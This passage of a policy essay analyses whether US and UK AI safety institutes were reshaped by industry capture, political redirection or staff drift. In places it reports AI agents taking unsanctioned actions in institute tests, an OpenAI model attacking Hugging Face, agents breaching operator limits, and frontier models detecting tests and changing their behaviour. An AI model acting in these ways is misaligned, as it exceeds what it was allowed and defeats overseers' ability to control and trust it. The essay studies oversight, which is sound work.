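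This could lead to capture. A company hints that it may share its next model later, or not at all. The institute's leaders know that their staff would have little to do without models, so they delay a critical report or choose a less awkward subject, without anyone ordering them to. After a few years, new staff take the softer approach for granted, and what began as capture has become part of the institute's culture. By then, an investigator would find it hard to separate the company's influence from the normalised deviance that Barnett and Finnemore described. Comparing drafts of reports from before and after a dispute over access would help.

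*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to the UK institute for the second time in a month. But the American government had asked for the models to be held back, so this refusal is weak evidence of what the company itself wanted. The Commons committee pointed out that most of the firms that make the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain therefore depends on both the companies and the governments that can give them orders.

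American officials have more leverage. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that can do this does not have to accept whatever access a company offers. But the White House holds this power, not the twelve or so testers at the Commerce Department, so the institute has to depend more on politicians in order to depend less on companies.

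### People and agreements

Hiring from AI companies gives an institute knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where developers are likely to have cut corners. But they may also share the developers' assumptions about which risks are serious, and may hope to work for them again. Recruits who accept lower pay to join a public institute probably care about its mission, which counts against Niskanen's view that officials want only bigger budgets. Even so, they may be unwilling to publish something that would ruin their chances of going back.

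Barnett and Finnemore's idea of insulation and the idea of capture both predict that people with the same training will overlook the same things. But capture should produce mistakes that favour the companies, while a narrow profession could also produce mistakes that hurt them, for example by exaggerating a danger that fascinates machine-learning researchers. Counting the institute's errors in both directions would therefore be better evidence of which problem it has than counting its former OpenAI employees.

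Politicians also move from government to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who launched the UK institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that Sunak had made any decision in office in expectation of the job, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to Anthropic. The case is a reason to have rules about such appointments, but not evidence that Anthropic influenced the institute.

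Formal agreements also tie governments and their institutes to AI companies. The UK government has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so it hopes to benefit from a company whose models its institute tests. The institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Joint research can improve the tests, but it can also make a harsh report more awkward, since staff would be criticising their colleagues on another project. Araujo and colleagues summarised critics' similar worry that the first institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

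### How much capture is there?

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for industry to gain influence, and 13 named advocacy. The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak regulation or none, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The interviews concerned American AI policy in general. They point to channels worth investigating, but expert opinion cannot show that any particular institute changed a finding to please a company.

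Later evidence is mixed. In August 2026, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* described results that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can have welcomed. The UK institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs by agents running on the companies' Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol models, though it found no resulting real-world harm. An institute that put its access first would probably have withheld these results. However, one frank report cannot rule out capture, because outsiders do not see the reports that an institute decides not to write.

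OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give their institute more money and support, according to ABC News. A company would want the institute to grow if it had captured it, but also if it sincerely wanted a competent examiner or preferred a single federal tester to fifty state laws. OpenAI's motive would be clearer if it had to decide whether to keep supporting the institute after a damaging report about one of its own models.

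Legal powers would change the relationship. In the speech, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate, which was created in 1833 with four inspectors because earlier laws to protect children had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause in its cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

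An institute that could call on such a power would have less reason to soften a report to keep its access. Enforcing the power against a company in California would still be difficult without American help. The clause would also give broad discretion to the government, so a minister who disliked a line of testing could decline the institute's requests to use the power.

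## Who changed the mission of the US institute?

Politicians made nearly all the documented changes to the US institute between 2023 and 2026. They rewrote its mission, removed a director after four days, stopped some of its reports and drew its senior staff towards the White House. There is much less evidence that staff drifted from the mandate. They kept much of the original testing programme going, but the new mission allowed most of that testing.

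### The founding and the 2025 rewrite

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It put the institute inside NIST. The institute's goal was to help the federal government evaluate and understand the most advanced AI systems, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. An early draft guide dealt with the misuse of models that could serve good or harmful ends. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) is a software trade association's reply to that draft, addressed to the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced the department's plan for a global network of similar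 institutes.

Kelly left soon after President Trump took office in January 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name and mission "under the direction of President Trump" (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

Part of the new mission had support in both parties. Eleven days earlier, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP had asked Lutnick to expand the institute's role to include assessing the most advanced Chinese models and comparing them with American ones, according to the committee's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025). Both tasks are in the June text. The letter may not have caused their inclusion, since the department could already have been drafting the text.

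Staff who feared the institute would be abolished would also have had a motive to suggest such a task to friendly lawmakers, which would be a form of staff influence. But the two lawmakers wrote that they looked forward to learning about the institute's ongoing work. That sounds more like lawmakers writing on their own initiative than at the staff's suggestion, though only emails and meeting records could settle it.

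### What the new text changed

The table pairs each main clause of the current mission with the nearest founding purpose. The middle column draws on Goldman's account, the institute's early plans, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), which said the original office defined AI's risks and offered guidance on reducing them.

| **Current mission** | **Nearest founding purpose** | **What changed** |
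|---|---|---|
| Be industry's main contact in government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Help the government understand advanced AI | Industry became a client as well as a subject of study |
| Write guidelines on security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Define AI's risks and offer guidance on reducing them | "Security" replaced a wider range of risks |
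| Make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for national security risks | Evaluate advanced systems with developers' cooperation | Testing stayed, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks |
| Compare American and adversary systems and track international competition | No specific focus on China | New task |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | No specific focus on China | New task |
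| Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure American "dominance" of AI standards | Build a global network of safety institutes | Cooperation gave way to competition |

Another clause, which is more about method than purpose, directs the institute to coordinate with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The text does not contain the word "safety".

The institute had no power to limit anyone, but Lutnick presented the rewrite as a release from regulation, saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." To show that the institute's staff had drifted into regulating, he would have needed an example of a company they had held back.

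Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the president of an advocacy group saw continuity in the focus on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic". The clauses on testing support the claim of continuity, but the clause on foreign regulation supports Stanciuc's view. That clause also creates a conflict of interest, because reporting a serious flaw in an American model would give foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

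By March 2026 the institute's own priorities leaned further towards promoting AI. Its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed five focus areas in a presentation (NIST, 2026). The first was to support the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and the second to shape the international environment in favour of American AI. The mission's listed tasks do not include spreading AI at home, so the first focus area could be a small case of staff drift. But Lutnick had said the institute would "enhance U.S. innovation", and Kane may have been following the secretary.

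### A director for four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director and lost the post four days later. Goldman reported that unnamed administration officials said nobody had told them about the appointment. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed the dismissal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

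Burns had no time to change the institute's work, so the dismissal was not a response to anything Burns did there. It shows that the institute's overseers coordinated poorly, since one part of the administration hired a director whom another part would not accept.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over at the end of April and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told reporters that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). This is plausible, because Fall had been an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary before taking the job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). However, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to Lutnick citing public reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked for the reasons in each case (Khanna, 2026).

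Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but in early November the institute still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it alongside the rest of the agency. A long vacancy weakens an institute even if nobody changes its mission. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to argue for a report that the White House dislikes. A vacancy could also make staff drift easier by giving staff more freedom over decisions that nobody senior is checking.

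### A part in pre-release testing

The administration's wishes changed again in spring 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws, which alarmed officials who had previously opposed AI oversight. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". In May the institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Goldman reported that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen.

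CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives. The politicians had moved the institute back toward its founding purpose without changing its mission statement, which already covered voluntary agreements and testing.

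The institute's tests seem to have had little effect on the decisions that followed. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the institute as only peripherally involved. The institute appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, but the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

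Members of Congress could not tell who was in charge. In a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in August, they asked which agencies and officials evaluated the risks of models and decided on their release, and what part the institute played. In October Reuters still described the institute as having a role in the administration's framework for pre-release testing. The rules of that framework are hard to check. In November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

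### The halt in publishing

Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the new testing agreements, and that in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models.

The halt was partial. The institute's web page shows an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July the American and British institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In October the institute issued guidance on AI incidents with two security agencies, and in November it published the draft guide to measuring uplift. ABC News therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research", since the institute had published guidance a few weeks earlier. However, the public cannot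 learn from guidance on methods how a particular model performed.

In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the institute to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In his letter, Khanna cited reports that the institute had stopped publishing those findings, and asked Lutnick to reply by 1 September.

Security and confidentiality may be good reasons to withhold some results, but they don't explain an omission about Chinese propaganda. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and a developer may share an unreleased model only in confidence. Yet the joint report on Kimi K3 did discuss hacking. Capture is also a poor explanation, because American developers compete with Chinese ones and would probably welcome official evidence that their rivals' models censor answers.

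Assessments of American models could still be subject to capture. The institute tests both American and Chinese models, but NIST's news list names the developer only for assessments of Chinese ones. Contracts with developers could explain the difference, or a political wish to embarrass only foreign companies. The testing agreements would help show which explanation is right, because they should state who can veto publication.

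### Closer to the White House

The institute took its current name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, following an executive order. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that the order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the term too, so the renaming was not specific to the institute. The mission barely changed. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* preserves the older opening sentence, which differs from the current one only in the institute's name and in using "AI" instead of "SI".

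The new reporting line matters more. In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

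Critics fear that officials close to the president will decide which findings appear. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman in May that evaluations could become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". The refusal to release documents on the testing framework adds to this concern because it came from Cairncross's office. But publishing stopped in June, months before the planned move, so the move cannot have caused the halt, though the two men's earlier role in managing the institute might have.

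The hopeful reading is that the institute, which was weak under the Commerce Department, will gain influence by reporting to the president's advisers. Officials largely ignored its tests in June, and they would find it harder to ignore staff who report to those advisers. The staff may also get money more easily. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

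Neither renaming has so far brought the institute a larger appropriation. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Transformer puts the total for 2026 at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

Both readings could prove right, because an institute can gain a say in release decisions while losing the freedom to publish findings that embarrass the president. Two things to watch are whether the next budget request is larger and whether the institute publishes a critical assessment of an American model.

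### Applying the four questions

| **Change** | **Who began it?** | **What did the principals want at the time?** | **Who gained?** | **What happened to the mission?** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New mission, June 2025** | Trump and Lutnick; House leaders had asked for the work on China | Help for industry and tests of Chinese AI | American developers, who gained an ally against foreign rules | Lutnick rewrote it |
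| **Burns's dismissal, April 2026** | The White House | They disagreed about the appointment | Opponents of Anthropic in the administration | No change on paper |
| **Fall's departure, July 2026** | Fall or the White House; accounts differ | A permanent director, according to Commerce | Nobody obvious | No change on paper, but no permanent leader |
| **Publishing halt, June 2026** | The administration | The Action Plan favoured publishing and later orders stopped it | Possibly developers with poor results | Testing continued, but the public learned less |
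| **Second renaming, autumn 2026** | Trump | One term for AI across government | Trump, who preferred the term | New wording only |
| **White House reporting line, 2026** | Lutnick, by inviting the two officials; then the White House | Closer coordination | The White House, and perhaps the institute | No change on paper, but more overseers |

Political redirection fits most of these changes, though only the first altered the institute's tasks in writing. Developers gained from that change, but the administration openly wanted to help them, so their gain alone doesn't establish capture. That would take evidence that companies had shaped what the administration wanted, such as a draft of the mission supplied by a company.

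The table is also biased towards political causes, because dismissals and new names make headlines and a tester quietly dropping a difficult experiment does not. The lack of reported staff drift is therefore weaker evidence against it than the number of reported political decisions might suggest.

### What the staff kept going

Some of the institute's founding work continued after its mission changed. Two sources told Transformer that the institute was still testing advanced models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name. The planned network of institutes also survived, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

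The technical guides show the same continuity. The series began in 2024 with the draft on misuse, then covered automated tests in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and later the statistics of evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The latest draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), returns to a question close to that of the first draft, because uplift includes help with misuse.

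Staff may have protected these projects by describing them in the new administration's language. If they did, they had little need to disobey, since the 2025 mission includes guidelines, tests and work on the risks of biological and chemical weapons. Continuing a project after Lutnick told them to stop, or hiding its real purpose from him, would have been staff drift, but no such case is publicly known.

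The October guidance on incidents is a harder case because it deals with loss of control, which is not among the dangers named in the mission. Goldman also associated worries about existential danger with the Biden administration. The guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. It recommends ten voluntary practices, such as building ways to shut an agent down quickly and sharing information about incidents with the public.

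But by October loss of control had become a demonstrable risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told Kratsios that this showed how urgent the institute's work was. Two security agencies also signed the guidance. The staff's expertise probably helped the government respond, but their principals had their own reasons to want the guidance. An internal draft from before July would be better evidence that staff had kept working on loss of control when politicians were not interested.

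### Which mission should count?

By Barnett and Finnemore's standard, an institute that obeys a rewritten mission cannot count as pathological, however far it has moved from its founding purpose. If its staff spent all of 2026 comparing Chinese models with American ones, they would be doing an important part of the 2025 mission while neglecting most of the work the institute was founded to do.

The problem is smaller for an organisation like the IMF, whose staff can appeal to its founding articles, than it was for the US institute, which had no founding statute.

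Using the founding mission as a permanent standard would not solve this problem, because voters can elect a government that wants something else. An institute that ignored the new government and kept following the old one would be drifting.

It is fairer to judge the staff by the mission in force when they acted, and to ask separately how far politicians changed that mission and whether they had good reasons. The staff's conduct shows no proven pathology. Lutnick's rewrite redirected the institute substantially, particularly in its clauses on industry and foreign regulation.

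Specifying the date of the mission does not help when orders conflict with the published text. In June 2026 the Action Plan still favoured publishing some assessments, while the administration was stopping them. Staff who complied with the administration obeyed their principals but departed from a written instruction. If the public learned less as a result, the institute was dysfunctional to that extent, but the cause was outside its own culture.

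Both missions require the institute to find out what leading AI models can do, so failing at that would count as a failure under either. Transformer observed that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and credit the US institute with none. If the American testers found nothing, they performed poorly under both missions, though a much smaller budget could explain that without any fault in their culture. If they privately reported vulnerabilities to the companies or the White House, they may have done the job well.

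## Has the UK institute's staff shaped its own mission?

Ministers made the largest changes to the UK institute. They founded it, renamed it, removed one subject from its remit and moved it to the Cabinet Office. Within those limits, staff were fairly free to choose their research. They also seem to have helped persuade ministers to worry about AI systems that escape human control, although company leaders and MPs were giving similar warnings.

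### From taskforce to security institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. Politicians and company leaders had therefore chosen the institute's subject before it had any staff.

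The taskforce of April 2023 became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the technology secretary presented its founding paper to Parliament. The paper gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI, promoting basic research on safety, and sharing what it learned.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, according to Longterm Wiki. The government said the institute would study topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle's department released the institute's research agenda on 6 May, and techUK (2025), a trade association, reported that the mission now centred on "the most serious risks posed by AI technology".

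That phrase leaves the staff considerable discretion to decide which risks are the most serious. Ministers founded the institute because they could not judge this themselves.

### What survived the new name

If ministers had controlled every detail, the research should have narrowed to weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The table compares the founding plan and early grants with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* and the work that followed it.

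| **Line of work** | **Before the renaming** | **After the renaming** | **Result** | **Did ministers approve?** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | In the founding plan | On the agenda, with the details withheld | Continued | Yes, by name in the announcement |
| **Cyber-attacks** | In the founding plan | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025 | Continued | Yes, by name in the announcement |
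| **Crime** | No team of its own | Research with the Home Office and law enforcement | New | Yes, by name in the announcement |
| **Loss of control** | In the founding plan | Separate teams for autonomous systems and for control | Grew | Kyle endorsed the agenda as a whole |
| **Alignment** | Part of the general task of safety research | Its own team, and a £15 million fund for outside researchers from July 2025 | Grew | Kyle endorsed the agenda and backed the fund |
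| **Persuasion** | In the founding plan | Experiments with human volunteers | Continued | Kyle endorsed the agenda as a whole |
| **Wider social effects** | In the founding plan; ministers announced £8.5 million of grants in 2024 | Research on "societal resilience" | Continued under a new name | Kyle endorsed the agenda as a whole |
| **Bias** | In the founding plan | Absent from the agenda's six risk areas | Dropped | Ministers excluded it |

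The institute's published work remained broader than the subjects in the announcement. Bias is the only subject it clearly dropped, and it did so because ministers said it should. However, plans and grants are an imperfect guide to how staff spend their time, and the institute keeps part of its programme secret.

Research on persuasion would have been easy to cut, because it is social science and less obviously connected to national security than research on computer viruses. In one of the institute's experiments, a "detective" chats with another player, who has been told either to be honest or to deceive, and tries to work out that player's gender. A chatbot can play either role, so researchers can measure how well it lies and how well it spots lies. The agenda justifies this work by calling such behaviour a critical link in the chain of events that leads to loss of control, and adds that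 the work could help researchers study cyber-attacks that rely on tricking people. The AI Security Institute was still publishing in this area in June 2026, when it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

Staff may have stressed security to protect research they valued. They may equally have believed the research mattered for security, since a model that can talk an employee into handing over a password is a security problem. The founding plan already included manipulation, so staff didn't need to invent a reason to study it.

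The agenda calls societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025", though the 2024 grants had covered much of the same ground. The topics are broad, including people relying too much on AI, markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact, and labour market changes that threaten the economy. A minister who wanted a narrow security body would probably have removed some of these. Kyle instead praised the document, saying it showed how the institute was "safeguarding our national security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*.

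Kyle's endorsement covers every item on the agenda, but it does not show who proposed each one or how closely he read it. Nearly every section ends with a note that staff may extend their plans after consulting experts, in ways "informed by government priorities". That reads like an invitation for ministers to intervene, but there is little public sign that they did, apart from the exclusion of bias.

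### Research on controlling AI

The work on alignment and control is the most likely example of staff initiative. Alignment research aims to build AI systems that do not try to cause harm, and control research aims to prevent harm from systems that might try. The government's examples in February 2025 all concerned people misusing AI. Three months later, two of the agenda's three sections on solutions dealt with systems that might cause harm of their own accord.

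A day after the agenda appeared, the AI Security Institute's alignment team explained its thinking in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It wrote that no known technical fix would be reliable for systems beyond human-level general intelligence. It planned to write out the argument that a given system is safe, find the steps that lack evidence, and turn them into problems for specialists in established fields such as theoretical computer science.

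The agenda's methods reflect the background of the people who chose them. One of its main projects builds on "debate", a technique that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the agenda was written, had proposed with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question that is too hard for a person to settle alone, and a human judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie will be harder to defend than to expose. A known obstacle is that a dishonest system can quickly produce a tangled argument that an honest one would need an impossibly long time to refute. The agenda proposes to look for a way around this.

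No minister would have come up with this method, and another chief scientist might well have preferred a different one. This fits Barnett and Finnemore's argument that experts bring their profession's view of a problem into the organisations they join. But ministers hired these experts to choose a method, and the theory predicts trouble only if the staff cling to it after it stops working. There is some reason for optimism, since the alignment team said in its agenda that it expected to move beyond its first approach as it found promising alternatives.

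A critic could object that the institute has gone further. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, which is different from fixing them. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes work that "extends beyond our risk assessments" to conducting and funding research on safety measures. This resembles how police training grew into plans for whole legal systems. A team that measures a danger soon learns that the safeguards are poor, and then wants to design better ones and pay others to help.

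The founding paper weakens this objection because it listed basic safety research as one of the institute's three original jobs. Ministers also publicly backed the alignment fund. The staff almost certainly influenced how large this work became, but they did so openly and with approval, so it is a use of discretion rather than staff drift. The fund is slightly harder to defend against a charge of capture, because its backers included Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

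### An adviser with two jobs

Officials can also influence a mission by advising the people who set it. In May 2026 The Star described Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then the prime minister.

In September 2026 Leung gave up both her full-time posts for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office said that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, would appoint another AI adviser in due course. If that person comes from outside the institute, its staff will have lost their most direct link to Downing Street.

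The tributes to Leung also show that much of an adviser's work is unrelated to the institute. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. She helped ministers with their economic plans as well as bringing them the institute's concerns.

On 12 October the government announced measures much closer to the institute's own research. According to the Cabinet Office, ministers would consider using a cyber security bill to protect essential services against loss of control, and would look at how to identify and report near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were already studying how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

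The institute had published its plans for research on loss of control 17 months earlier, so the order of events is consistent with staff influence. But an OpenAI model had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, and after that ministers would probably have taken up the subject even if the institute had never mentioned it.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's directors are Henry de Zoete, who was an AI adviser in Downing Street under Sunak, and Nate Burnikell. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated Sunday 29 November. The next afternoon, Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the Commons committees. One of those MPs published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

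In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this sped up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the second, they concluded, again warning of uncertainty, that on "the current course" AI's abilities might grow faster than people's capacity to supervise and restrain it.

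ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises the evidence behind this. OpenAI said that for each day its researchers worked, they each directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI was leading 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An automated monitor at Anthropic flagged about 100,000 records of agents' actions, and people looked at roughly 50 of them.

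Several of the most striking numbers therefore came from the companies. The institute added results from its own tests, but it could not have counted OpenAI's agents by itself. Companies choose what to measure and disclose, so they have some influence over what the prime minister hears, even if every figure is accurate. These particular figures don't seem to serve the companies' interests, though, since they make a strong case for regulation.

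The letter was bolder than the institute's usual publications. DIGIT, a technology news site, noted that the institute's first report on trends in frontier AI was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The passages of the letter that Burnham read out also make no recommendations, but their warning about "the current course" encourages a government to change it.

Did the experts set the agenda, or did they supply what Burnham had asked for? Burnham gave them much of the credit. He told the committee that his intervention had come from the institute, people in the AI companies and other leaders. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

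The timing suggests the opposite. The letter arrived the day before Burnham faced the committee. His office published it about ten minutes after its own press release, and on the same day the AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer*, which explains recursive self-improvement to a general reader. Officials do not usually produce all of this over a weekend by chance. Burnham had also said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

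Others had also been pressing Burnham. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reported that Darren Jones, a former minister, wrote to him asking for a new treaty and for AI to go on the G7 and G20 agendas. Jones cited a warning from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors signed their letter. When Burnham set out four principles for controlling AI, Liam Byrne pointed out that they echoed a report Byrne's committee had published less than two weeks earlier.

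Most likely, Burnham had already decided to make AI a theme of the G20 presidency and wanted the institute's authority behind a stronger message. This would be a domestic version of what Abbott and Snidal called laundering. The staff could still have had real influence over how alarming the message was, because Burnham relied on someone else's assessment when he said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months.

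What the institute received afterwards is better evidence of staff influence. Burnham's office said that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. The May 2025 agenda had listed turning research into international standards as one of the institute's three main routes to impact, so the prime minister was giving the staff a job they had said they wanted eighteen months earlier. The Budget also put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, though some of the money will go to cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils.

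### Seventeen days without new models

Two months before the letter, the institute could do little when a more powerful government objected. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews. They put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report of the request on 24 September to the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October, so the real interruption may have been longer.

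The institute had no legal power to demand the models, a gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put second on its list of ten. Its staff could argue for access, but the companies and the American government decided whether to grant it. In Bauer and Ege's terms, the institute had autonomy of will but lacked autonomy of action. Staff had chosen to study the most advanced systems before release, but officials in Washington could stop them with a request.

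The interruption would have affected some of the research more than the rest. Alignment theory, experiments on how chatbots influence people, and tests of models that anyone can download do not require access to unreleased models. If that access became unreliable, staff would have a good reason to spend more time on this work and less on the testing that ministers founded the institute to do. The cause would be dependence on companies and on Washington, but from outside the change would look like staff drift because nobody in government would have ordered it. The institute's publications in 2027 should show whether its balance of work has shifted this way.

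Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend making this shift deliberately. They want the institute to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do, and argue that it can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also warn against overstretching the technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder, though the institute already runs grant programmes.

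### Rost's ratings

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, places this weakness in a wider comparison. Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, from software that American courts use in sentencing to the voluntary promises of the leading AI companies. The UK institute comes fifth when Rost orders them by how far the AI outstrips the people overseeing it. Each arrangement received a rating of strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions:

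- legitimacy, which requires reasons that the people affected could accept
- accountability, which requires an independent forum that can impose consequences
- corrigibility, which requires an outside authority able to correct or halt the AI system
- non-domination, which requires that affected people can contest decisions
- subsidiarity, which requires that decisions rest at the lowest level that can make them well
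- resilience, which requires that one failure does not bring down the whole arrangement

Across the six cases, legitimacy and non-domination were strained more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, which seemed to depend more on good institutional design. Rost also found that systems are opaque for different reasons. A sentencing tool is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret, so a court could solve the problem by ordering disclosure. Frontier models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and more documents will not help much with that.

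If Rost is right, ministers will find it increasingly hard to check the institute's judgement, and its staff will gain influence whether they seek it or not. A minister who sees every test result may still not know whether the model was behaving normally during the test.

The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, as Rost largely acknowledges. One analyst designed the framework and made all 36 ratings, and another reader might easily call a "strained" case "adequate". The six cases also cannot separate the difficulty of overseeing very capable AI from the weakness of young institutions, because the arrangements for the most capable systems are also among the newest. The dimensions measure how well an arrangement works at one moment, so an institute whose staff had ignored their minister for years could get the same scores as one whose staff had followed every instruction.

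## Do the institutes' tests come to replace their purpose?

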